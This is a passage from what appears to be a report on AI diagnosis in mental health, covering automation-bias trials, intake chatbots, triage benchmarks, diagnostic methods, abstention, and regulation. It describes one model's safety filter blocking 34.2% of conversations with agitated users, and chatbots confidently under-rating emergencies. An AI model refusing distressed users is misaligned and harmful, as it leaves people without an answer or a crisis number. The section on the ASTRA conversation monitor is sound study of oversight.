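In an early experiment of this kind in psychiatry, Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients with depression. Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong.

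Five experienced psychopharmacologists had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). The table shows the clinicians' average scores:

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Incorrect recommendation | 0.299 |
| Incorrect recommendation that cited four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |

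Wrong advice lowered the score by 0.058, a small but statistically significant effect (Cohen's d of 0.16). Correct advice raised it by 0.027, which could be due to chance. The clinicians were about equally confident in all conditions.

These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate the tool would have to be to help. If p is the share of recommendations that are correct, the gains and losses balance when:

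p × 0.027 = (1 − p) × 0.058

This gives a p of about 0.68. The simulated tool was right two-thirds of the time, just below p, and clinicians scored almost the same on average with its advice as without it (0.356 against 0.357). The estimate of p is imprecise because the gain from correct advice is so uncertain.

Distrust of good advice lowered the clinicians' scores more than wrong advice did, although the experiment is better known for the harm from wrong advice. A clinician who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it, and greater familiarity went with lower accuracy. The clinicians' distrust may still have been sensible. Antidepressant classes have similar average response rates, so the five experts'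 "best" drug may not have been much better than the clinicians' own choice.

Radiologists often followed wrong advice in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

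The mammogram study began with ten correct suggestions, which may explain much of the difference between its results and those of the antidepressant study. In the antidepressant study, Jacobs and colleagues presented each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants would not form an opinion of any one model's accuracy. A psychiatric clinic would be more like the mammogram study in this respect, because its staff would use one product every day and get used to it being right.

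The most relevant recent experiment is a small one, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In it, 21 clinicians and trainees each read the records of four children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software called ADIS underlined behaviour that matched the DSM criteria and suggested a decision. Participants made the right decision 57% of the time with ADIS and 67% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

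Participants were right 62.5% of the time when ADIS was correct and 40% of the time when it was wrong. But they made only ten decisions with wrong advice. The four by people who hadn't completed their medical training were all wrong, while four of the six by people who had were right. The wrong advice also came with only two of the eight records, which may have been harder. With so few decisions, the difference between trainees and qualified clinicians justifies a larger study but little more.

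In one of the two records, the researchers accidentally left a sentence stating that the child had autism. ADIS suggested that the child did not. Two of the six participants who saw this suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the same record without ADIS, so the software can't be the only reason that people overlooked the sentence.

General medicine has larger and more rigorous trials. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, had 44 doctors diagnose six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave half the doctors error-free suggestions and the other half suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of each group consulted them, and the doctors given flawed advice scored significantly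 lower, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the course didn't make them immune to bad advice. Because the trial compared good advice with bad, it can't show how much of the gap came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice doing harm.

Doctors may also keep trusting software after seeing evidence that it is wrong. The trade publication DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which an AI misclassified how well patients would respond to a fictitious treatment. Doctors still tended to trust its classifications after seeing results that contradicted them.

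On average, AI advice seems to help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. It also cites meta-analyses that found an average benefit for several diagnostic tasks, though with a substantial risk of publication bias. AI advice can help on average even if wrong advice does harm, as long as the tool is right often enough. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, correct advice raised dermatologists' accuracy by 3 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. By the same calculation as for antidepressants, the tool would have to be right more than about 70% of the time to help on average.

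In Sun and colleagues' test on psychiatric hospital records, the best general LLM named the right disorder 60% of the time. The 70% figure doesn't transfer directly, because it depends on the task and on how well clinicians do without help. Newer models may also do better. But the figure shows why a tool that helps in one specialty could do harm in another.

These trials also miss the second step in Ms C's case. A written case gives every participant the same facts, but in a real appointment, advice can change which facts the doctor collects. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised simulation, is closer to practice because the AI made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient. It covered primary care rather than psychiatry, and it also raised the problem of overreliance.

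### What Limbic Access tells clinicians

Limbic Access, one of the two NHS intake chatbots, sends clinicians a report before they assess a patient. According to NICE, the report covers the patient's main concerns, risk level and questionnaire scores, along with "diagnosis predictors". The software also suggests problem descriptors, the diagnostic labels that the services use.

Suggesting a label doesn't strictly break the manual's rule against labelling patients before a clinician has assessed them, but the clinician may read the suggestion before asking the first question. The error in Ms C's case began this way. NICE's endorsement of Limbic Access as an intake tool doesn't cover the suggested labels, because NICE excluded that function from its evaluation.

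Limbic claims that the software "identifies common mental health conditions with 93% accuracy". The figure comes from Limbic's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Assessments in Talking Therapies Through Machine Learning* (2024), which combines three studies covering more than 20,000 patients. The model ranks eight common diagnoses by probability, and Limbic counts the result as correct if the patient's actual diagnosis is in the top two, so a patient with PTSD counts as correctly identified even if the model ranks depression first and PTSD second.

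This measure is reasonable for the model's immediate purpose of choosing extra questionnaires for the patient to fill in before the assessment, but it is not the probability that the first suggestion is right. It also needs a baseline, because a program that always named the two most common diagnoses would often be right.

Limbic also doesn't explain in this summary how clinicians made the "actual diagnosis" used as the reference standard. If it was one clinician's routine diagnosis, it would be a weak standard for depression and anxiety, as the DSM-5 field trials showed. In the live-data part of the evaluation, clinicians might also have read the chatbot's report before making the diagnosis, and the measured accuracy would then include agreement that the report had helped to produce. The model could not correctly classify patients whose condition isn't among the eight.

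*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (2023), a study of 64,862 people at nine services, provides the best evidence that the Limbic Access chatbot helps patients. About a third had referred themselves through the chatbot, and the rest had come by phone, web form or their doctor. Those who used the chatbot had shorter assessments and waits, dropped out less, changed treatment level less often and recovered more often. Some of the researchers work for Limbic.

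Patients were not randomly assigned to the chatbot, so those who chose it may have differed from the others. The researchers adjusted for severity, but they measured it by the treatment level the service assigned, which depends partly on the assessment the chatbot was supposed to improve. They had no demographic data on people who came by other routes. They also treated fewer changes of treatment level as a sign of more accurate assessment, but this evidence is indirect because a misdiagnosed patient can stay at the same level throughout treatment.

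The study also reports that the software copies all the chatbot's data into the patient's electronic record, and that the service uses the PHQ-9 score and any risk factors to decide how long the assessment should be. A mild case may get a shorter appointment. If someone with bipolar disorder refers herself between episodes and scores low, the clinician may have less time to find out about her earlier episodes.

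### NICE's assessment and the case for chatbot intake

NICE considered ten sources of evidence on Limbic Access and three on its rival, Wysa. Most of the information came from the companies or from papers written mostly by people affiliated with them. NICE said this did not invalidate the findings but made independent research more important. The Wysa data had no comparison group.

Clinical and patient experts told NICE that the algorithms in some of these tools might present information selectively and so increase the risk of an inaccurate diagnosis. A clinician can catch a false statement in a report by asking the patient about it, but nothing in the report would show that something was left out. A summary of Ms C's conversation could be accurate in every sentence and still omit "I've had wild patches before", the best clue to her illness.

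The argument for chatbots is that human intake is already poor. The same experts told NICE that less experienced staff often collect too little information, which leads to incorrect diagnoses. A chatbot asks every patient the full list of questions at any hour, and the experts expected clinicians to use the time saved for better conversations. Limbic claims to save 12.7 minutes per assessment. Ms C's doctor might also have missed her mania if a tired administrator had taken her details by phone, so the chatbot should be compared with that phone call rather than a perfect interview.

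NICE judged the tools low risk, partly because they inform the clinician's judgement instead of replacing it. The automation bias experiments weaken that argument, because their participants could also reject the advice.

Independent studies could settle whether the chatbots improve diagnosis. Experts suggested to NICE that researchers compare the problem descriptors from ordinary assessments with those from a gold-standard assessment. Doing this for patients who used a chatbot and for patients who came by other routes would give the sensitivity and specificity for each group, and would show whether selective reports cause more errors than incomplete phone calls.

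### Chatbot advice without a clinician

Someone who asks a general chatbot for an opinion has nobody to check the answer and may have little basis for judging it. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, members of the public couldn't reliably tell AI-written medical answers from doctors' answers.

A patient may also repeat a chatbot's opinion to a doctor. If Ms C asks a chatbot about her symptoms and then tells her doctor "I've got depression", the doctor may not know that the diagnosis came from software, and so can't judge how much to trust it.

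For people who don't see a clinician, the most important part of the answer is often whether they need help and how soon. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested this with 112 invented psychiatric cases. Each chatbot read one message about each case and chose one of four levels of urgency. The table combines the results for all 15:

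| Care the person needed | Right level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46.2% | 53.8% | Not possible |
| Within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediately | 94.5% | Not possible | 5.5% |

The chatbots made 786 mistakes, and in 763 of them (97%) they recommended more urgent care than the person needed. They recommended immediate assessment for nearly half of the people who could have waited a day or two. Since most people who ask a chatbot about their mood aren't in an emergency, false alarms would be even more common in ordinary use. Some users might go to hospital unnecessarily, and others might learn to ignore the advice.

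The 5.5% represents 23 of 415 answers to emergencies, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1.8% and 15.9%. In all 23, the chatbots recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Many of the explanations described severe deterioration but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. Severe mania can be an emergency without either, because someone can ruin their finances or stop eating and sleeping. The chatbots also reported high confidence in all 23 answers, so a user couldn't have identified the mistakes by asking how sure they were.

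Some of the apparent errors are debatable, because fifty clinicians who rated the same cases agreed only moderately (kappa 0.50), and less on the two middle levels than on the extremes. But when Weilnhammer and colleagues counted only cases that at least 75% of clinicians rated as emergencies, the chatbots under-rated 8.1% of them, slightly more than without that restriction.

Real users would probably get worse advice than these figures suggest. Each test message contained all the facts needed for the decision, and half were longer than 564 words. Someone in a crisis may write two lines and leave out the most important fact, and the test didn't measure whether the chatbots would ask for it. The researchers tested the underlying models, not the consumer apps, which can behave differently. They cite a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, under-rated 51.6% of emergencies in mostly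 non-psychiatric cases. Newer models did not reliably recognise more emergencies than older ones from the same company.

A chatbot may also recognise a crisis but fail to direct the person to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written messages in the voice of people at risk of suicide or self-harm. For each conversation, clinicians also approved a list of things a good reply should do, and three LLMs judged which of these things each reply did.

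The typical model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis, 70.3% of those for directing the person to practical help and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Even when a model met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one referral step 35.3% of the time. That rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

The 35.3% overstates how often a person would be left without help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, usually a crisis line or an emergency service. The other 5.5% offered none, which works out at about 2% of all the conversations where the model had recognised the crisis. Most failures were vague or partial advice, such as giving a general helpline when the clinician's list required a specific service or a safety step.

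Longer replies tended to score higher because they had more room to cover the list. A distressed person may not read 700 words, and the test didn't measure whether anyone would call the number. Its criteria assume US crisis services, so the results may not apply in other countries.

One model in the test gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A safety test that counts refusals as successes would count every blocked conversation as a success, although the user would have received no answer and no phone number to call for help.

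Many of these tests use explicit statements of distress, which are easier to recognise than hints. The company Mpathic had clinicians design 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and ran them on six leading models. The chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged gradually, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Someone becoming manic over a week of late-night chats might describe increasingly ambitious plans without ever mentioning a symptom.

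## Detecting and limiting the errors

Most methods for reducing misclassification address only one kind of error. Testing a voice model on new speakers, or on silence, can show that it has learned features of the recordings rather than signs of illness. But these tests won't help with an LLM that reads Ms C's symptoms correctly and then names the wrong disorder. To reduce that error, researchers have mostly tried to make the LLM follow the diagnostic manual's rules.

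### Decision trees

LLMs tend to name too many disorders when asked to diagnose a case. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues measured this in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (2026), using teaching cases from a DSM-5-TR casebook. GPT-4o found 76.7% of the correct diagnoses, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it named were correct.

The researchers then used decision trees, series of questions that rule disorders in or out. The trees came from American Psychiatric Association Publishing's *DSM-5-TR® Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, which has thirty, each starting from a symptom. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that the team turned the trees into yes-or-no questions for the LLM to answer. Its answers led to a diagnosis, so it never had to propose one itself.

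| GPT-4o | Asked directly | With decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 40.4% | 65.3% |
| Correct diagnoses found, per 100 in the answer key | 77 | 71 |
| Wrong diagnoses named along with them | 113 | 38 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The trees removed about two-thirds of the wrong diagnoses and about six of every 77 correct ones. They probably cause some missed diagnoses, because they significantly reduced sensitivity in four of the study's six experiments, although the loss for GPT-4o could be due to chance.

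Ms C's case, in the version where she is depressed now and had a ten-day manic episode years ago, shows how a tree works. This is a simplified tree for low mood:

| Question | Answer for Ms C | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a drug or medicine explain the low mood? | No | Next question |
| 2. Does a medical condition, such as an underactive thyroid, explain it? | No, her blood test is normal | Next question |
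| 3. Has she had at least five symptoms in the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, with distress or impairment? | Yes | She is in a major depressive episode |
| 4. Has she had two weeks or more of psychosis without a mood episode? | No | This rules out schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder |
| 5. Has she ever had a manic episode? | Yes | Bipolar I disorder |
| 6. Has she ever had a hypomanic episode? | Not asked | "Yes" would mean bipolar II disorder, "no" major depressive disorder |

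An LLM that simply listed diagnoses might give Ms C major depressive disorder, bipolar I disorder and insomnia disorder. The tree gives her one.

Some of the questions still take judgement. The third requires deciding which symptoms to count, because the criteria in UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) exclude symptoms clearly due to another medical condition. If Ms C had only five symptoms and one was tiredness from anaemia, the count would be four and the answer would change to "no".

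The chance of a mistake also grows with each question along the path. If an LLM answered each question correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would answer all five of Ms C's questions correctly only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In early versions of the trees, the models confused "substance use" with the side effects of medicines and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them, so the researchers had to reword the questions.

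A decision tree can't correct for a fact missing from the patient's account. If Ms C doesn't mention the ten days, an LLM that must answer yes or no to question 5 will probably answer "no", and the tree will then lead to a diagnosis of major depressive disorder. Sarma told Dolan that diagnosing teaching cases is much easier than diagnosing real patients, and that the models would probably perform "much worse in the real world".

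### Asking the patient another question

A tool that is missing a fact can ask the patient for it. *WiseMind* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) turns the DSM's decision trees into an interview. At each question, one LLM agent decides whether the patient meets the criterion, doesn't meet it, needs to give more details, or has contradicted an earlier answer. A second agent words the next question kindly. If Ms C said "I've had wild patches before", the first agent should ask for details before moving on.

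The system interviewed simulated patients with depressive, bipolar and anxiety disorders. It reached the right diagnosis 80.2% of the time when both agents used GPT-4o and 85.6% when each used a different model. Accuracy was 55.5% without the option to ask for more details and 49.8% without the check for contradictions.

Contradictions in a patient's answers can affect the diagnosis. In a sample interview in *Supplementary Material*, by Wu, Wan and colleagues, the simulated patient says the low mood began about three months ago and later says about three weeks ago. Either duration is long enough for major depression, but a similar discrepancy could decide a diagnosis of schizophrenia, for which the DSM requires six months of signs.

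These accuracy figures are weaker than they look:

- They seem to come from only 64 patients. The paper reports 1,206 simulated conversations, but the percentages for the 85.6% version match 21 right out of 24 for depression, 14 out of 15 for bipolar disorder and 19 out of 25 for anxiety.
- The LLM that wrote the patients' stories had the relevant path through the tree in its instructions. Every patient therefore fitted the tree that WiseMind used, and real patients often won't.
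- People with a computing background also played patients in 180 sessions, but they rated the system's helpfulness and empathy. Those sessions don't show how accurate it is with human beings.

The drop in accuracy without follow-up questions is more convincing than the 85.6% figure, because both versions interviewed the same kind of patient. But a follow-up question only helps if the patient can answer it accurately. Someone who remembers a manic episode as the best two weeks of her life may honestly say she has never had such a problem.

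In one of 30 deliberately awkward test conversations, a wrong decision led to a misdiagnosis that the system did not notice. In another, a patient who said very little finished the interview without a diagnosis, which was arguably the right result.

### Self-verification

Decision trees take experts a long time to write and refine. Having the LLM check its own list of diagnoses takes less expert time. Sarma (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, tested this on 106 cases from the same casebook, as a follow-up to the decision-tree study. After each model listed its diagnoses, a program prompted it to compare them two at a time and decide whether the patient needed both or whether one was better explained by the other. If the model kept only one, the program deleted the other.

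The study used two ordinary LLMs, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two reasoning models, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Newer models have replaced all four. The answer key contained 163 diagnoses:

| Model | Wrong diagnoses before the check | After | Correct diagnoses before the check | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133 | 79 | 124 | 121 |
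| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 72 | 125 | 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 67 | 127 | 121 |
| o3-pro | 48 | 40 | 135 | 126 |

The reasoning models produced fewer wrong diagnoses even before self-verification. Both reasoning and self-verification significantly raised positive predictive value, and neither significantly changed sensitivity.

But the check seems to help strong models much less. It removed 54 wrong diagnoses and 3 correct ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash's lists, but 8 wrong and 9 correct ones from o3-pro's. The statistical analysis found no sign that the benefit depended on the type of model, although Sarma warns that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. For today's stronger models, a check like this might delete about as many correct diagnoses as wrong ones.

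Self-verification can only remove diagnoses from the model's list, so it reduces overdiagnosis but not missed diagnoses. If the model's only diagnosis for Ms C is major depressive disorder, the check never runs because there is no second diagnosis to compare it with.

The casebook is also a poor test of how models assess healthy people, because 105 of its 106 cases have at least one diagnosis. All four models named a disorder in the one case that had none. One case proves little, but many people who ask a chatbot whether they are ill are well, so a test of overdiagnosis should include many healthy people.

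The casebook may also have been in the models' training data. To test for this, Sarma gave each model the first part of every case and asked it to continue. None reproduced a sentence exactly, which makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Searching the manual with CapyEngine

CapyEngine, the diagnostic tool that Wang and Jiang built, uses the DSM as a searchable database instead of a set of questions. It works in four steps:

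1. GPT-3.5 extracts a list of symptoms from the clinician's description.
2. For each symptom, a search finds the 10 to 30 entries in the database that are closest in meaning.
3. GPT-3.5 checks which of these really match, and rejects matches if, for example, the description denies the symptom.
4. The program ranks the disorders linked to the remaining matches.

Wang and Jiang compared it with ChatGPT-4o and three people with mental-health training on 35 questions from medical and psychology licensing exams. The table shows how many times the correct diagnosis appeared on each list:

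| Position of the correct diagnosis | CapyEngine | ChatGPT-4o | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first ten | 22 | 35 | 29 |
| In the first five | 20 | 35 | 29 |
| First | 17 | 11 | 20 |

CapyEngine put the correct diagnosis first more often than ChatGPT-4o, but with only 35 questions the difference could easily be due to chance. Wang and Jiang present CapyEngine as the most consistent of the three because its score fell least between the first row and the last. This advantage is doubtful, since a tool that never listed the right diagnosis would be perfectly consistent by this measure.

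CapyEngine's list omitted the correct diagnosis for 13 of the 35 questions. ChatGPT-4o never omitted it, although the exam questions may have been in its training data. A search tool's main purpose is to remind clinicians of possibilities they have overlooked, which could reduce diagnostic overshadowing, and CapyEngine omits the right answer too often to do this well. A newer LLM might do the first and third steps better than GPT-3.5.

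The seven professionals and trainees who tried CapyEngine liked its reminders of rare disorders and its colour-coded matches between symptoms and criteria. The matches let a clinician check why the tool suggested a disorder. But the tool works only from what the clinician types in. If Ms C's doctor never asks about mania, his description won't include it, and CapyEngine has no step that prompts him to ask.

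### Abstention

Some cases don't contain enough information for a diagnosis, and a tool that must answer anyway has to guess. Abstention lets the tool give no result, and developers usually add it by setting two thresholds. Suppose a classifier scores each child from 0 to 1 for autism. With one threshold at 0.5, a child who scores 0.51 gets the same "autism" result as one who scores 0.99. With thresholds at 0.3 and 0.75, the tool reports "not autism" for scores below 0.3, "autism" for scores above 0.75, and "no result" for scores in between.

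Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, tried many pairs of thresholds on videos of 1,031 children, 588 of them autistic. They had chosen variable videos and raters on purpose to make the task difficult. The table shows the most balanced results they found for one classifier as they allowed it to set more children aside:

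| Largest share of children without a result | Accuracy for the rest | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.6% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| 10% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| 30% | 76.3% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 74.9% |

When the classifier sets aside 30% of the children (about 309), its wrong answers fall from about 324 to 171 and its right answers fall from about 707 to 551. It would therefore have been right on roughly half of the children it set aside, no better than a coin toss, so these are the cases a tool should set aside.

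Ko and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds from millions of possible pairs, using the same videos that they used to measure the results, so accuracy for new children would probably be somewhat lower.

### Canvas Dx

Canvas Dx, a diagnostic aid for autism in children aged 18 to 72 months, was the first product with an abstention rule to reach this market. It returns "indeterminate" when a child's score falls between its two thresholds. The table compares results from its trial, its first prescriptions and its use in a hospital. Innolitics' *Canvas Dx* (2025) reproduces the FDA summary containing the trial figures, and Albitar and colleagues report the main results from the first prescriptions. The hospital figures come from *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026).

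| | Trial | First prescriptions after release | Washington children's hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 425 | 254 | 28 |
| Children with autism | 29% | 55% | 68% |
| No result | 68% | 37% | 21% |
| Sensitivity, among children with a result | 98.4% | 99.1% | 94.1% |
| Specificity, among children with a result | 78.9% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 80.8% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Share of all autistic children who got a positive result | About 52% | 79% | 84% |

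In the trial, the device missed only one of the 64 autistic children who got a result. But about 120 of the 425 children were autistic, so almost half of the autistic children got no result. A parent who read only that the sensitivity was 98.4% would overestimate the chance that the device would identify an autistic child.

The positive predictive value rose from 80.8% to 92.4% after release, mostly because a larger share of the children were autistic. Even if the specificity had stayed as it was in the trial, the predictive value would have risen to about 91%, so the increase doesn't show that the device improved much.

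The hospital study is recent but very small. Only five children without autism got a result, and the device classified four of them correctly, so the true specificity could be anywhere from 38% to 96%, not necessarily the reported 80%. The methods also don't describe withholding the device's report from the paediatricians who made the final diagnosis, so the report could have influenced the diagnosis it was compared with.

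Becker's Hospital Review's *AI device shortens autism diagnosis time* reports that in another test, in primary care in Missouri, 52% of 80 children (about 42) got a result, with no false positives or negatives. With so few children, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The insurer BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina has also questioned the trial. Its *Digital Health Technologies* estimates that 40% of participants dropped out, partly because of the pandemic, and finds it unclear whether doctors should use the device to confirm autism, rule it out, or both. In the trial, it appeared better at ruling autism out, because 56 of 57 negative results were right, compared with 63 of 78 positive ones.

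After the device's release, about 30% of children with an "indeterminate" result turned out to be autistic, so doctors shouldn't treat that result as a weak "negative". Children who get it still need to see a specialist, so the device shortens the wait only for those who get a definite result.

Abstention works only if the tool's score is low or middling when the tool is likely to be wrong. The 15 false positives in the trial all scored above the upper threshold. A voice model that had learned to rely on the hum of an air conditioner could give equally confident scores to every patient recorded in the same room. LLMs don't normally come with a reliable score. Sarma notes that the confidence an LLM reports when asked is not reliable, and the chatbots that under-rated psychiatric emergencies reported high confidence every time.

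### Hidden trial runs and reviews of errors

A silent trial can show how a tool performs in a particular clinic, which a test on stored cases can't. The software scores real patients as they arrive, but clinicians make their diagnoses without seeing the output. Researchers then compare the scores with the diagnoses. The Canvas Dx trial used this design.

A silent trial can show whether a tool performs well with the clinic's own microphones, patients and base rates. It also keeps the tool from influencing the diagnosis that researchers score it against, which may have happened in Limbic's live-data evaluation. Few LLMs have had a similar test, because most studies of LLM diagnosis use stored records or written cases.

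Cost is one reason. The number of ill people that researchers need to estimate a tool's sensitivity is roughly:

Number needed = 3.84 × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin of error²

To measure a tool's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, a clinic needs about 61 people with the disorder if the sensitivity is about 80%. If 10% of its patients have the disorder, it has to give structured interviews to about 610 people to find them. For schizoaffective disorder, which is much rarer, a single clinic could not interview enough people.

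A silent trial also can't measure automation bias, because clinicians don't see the output. To find out whether the tool leads them to better or worse diagnoses, the clinic would need a second stage in which some clinicians see the output and others don't. If the software detects a suicide plan, someone has to see that output the same day, so the trial needs a rule for such cases before it begins.

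Clinicians can then review the disagreements and sort them by type, as psychiatrists did for the Korean cancer interviews. Sorting helps developers choose a remedy. An LLM that misjudges how long a symptom must last or how severe it must be may need explicit rules, while an ambiguous transcript calls for asking the patient another question. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the tool and the clinician agreed, which the Korean review left out.

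### Monitoring live conversations

Developers keep changing chatbots after release, and users write things that no test anticipated. One response is to have a second AI system read the conversations. Szoke's *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* describes a 2026 test of one such monitor, ASTRA. ASTRA gives GPT-5 a whole conversation between a user and an AI therapist and asks it to check for eight problems. Four concern the user, such as thoughts of self-harm, and four the AI, such as flirting or responding badly to a user's thoughts of self-harm.

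Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations for the test, about half of them with subtle signs of risk. Two people rated each conversation, and a third settled their disagreements. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Conversations with it | Found by ASTRA | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shows thoughts of self-harm | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| AI responds badly to thoughts of self-harm | 23 | 17 | 0 |
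| AI is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 25 | 17 | 1 |

ASTRA was perfect at recognising users at risk but much less reliable at recognising bad replies to them. The second task matters more for a monitor, which is meant to catch the chatbot's mistakes. It is also harder, because a reply may be bad only because it leaves something out.

There were no false alarms, but only 79 of the conversations had no sign of self-harm, so the results are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 5%. At OpenAI's rate of explicit suicidal planning, a 5% false alarm rate would mean more than 30 false alarms for each person at risk. Szoke describes the findings as groundwork and says that ASTRA isn't ready for real use.

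ASTRA's eight problem categories don't include misdiagnosis. A chatbot could politely tell a tired student that she has bipolar disorder and include a crisis number, and the monitor would have no category for the error. Developers could add a category for naming a disorder without enough evidence, but the monitor would then have to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and current LLMs are poor at that.

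### What the FDA allows

The FDA first authorised Canvas Dx in 2021 as an aid for clinicians, and its label must state that it isn't a stand-alone diagnostic. Under the rules for this type of device, the manufacturer must publish the device's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values and explain how it chose the cut-offs, which is more than the makers of most mental-health software disclose.

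In April 2025 the FDA also approved a plan that lets the manufacturer retrain the model and move the thresholds, within agreed limits, without a new application each time. This allows the company to correct errors it finds in ordinary use. However, the version a clinic uses next year may differ from the one tested in the trial, so the published accuracy figures need to be updated when the device changes.

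At the end of 2025, the FDA's list included no mental-health device based on generative AI. In November 2025, the agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should evaluate such devices. The committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression and then riskier versions, including one that would diagnose people without a clinician. Members stressed the need for human oversight, evidence from clinical trials and monitoring after release. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's recommendations.

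These controls apply to products that their makers intend for diagnosis or treatment, so they usually don't cover a general chatbot that answers "Do I have ADHD?"

### State and European law

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows licensed professionals to use AI for administrative tasks and some support work, such as keeping notes. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist, or detect emotions or mental states. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each.

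The ban on detecting mental states goes further than most of the methods above because it applies even if the software is accurate and a clinician checks its output. It would seem to cover a voice classifier that flagged low mood during a therapy session. The ban prevents errors by such tools, but it would also keep out a tool that noticed something the therapist had missed. It does little about people who ask a general chatbot for a diagnosis at home.

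The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition mainly by where it is used. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites these systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as reasons for concern. These shortcomings correspond to three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues set for reading emotion from a face.

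The medical exception is narrow. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission said a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or in schools would not qualify for it. A hospital can still use emotion recognition to help diagnose a patient, as long as the system meets the rules for medical devices.

The Act also defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Using a classroom camera to detect sadness in pupils is therefore illegal, but this ban doesn't cover software that searches the same pupils' messages for signs of depression. The evidence on accuracy doesn't support this distinction, since text classifiers also misread jokes, lyrics and homework.

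Outside workplaces and schools, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.
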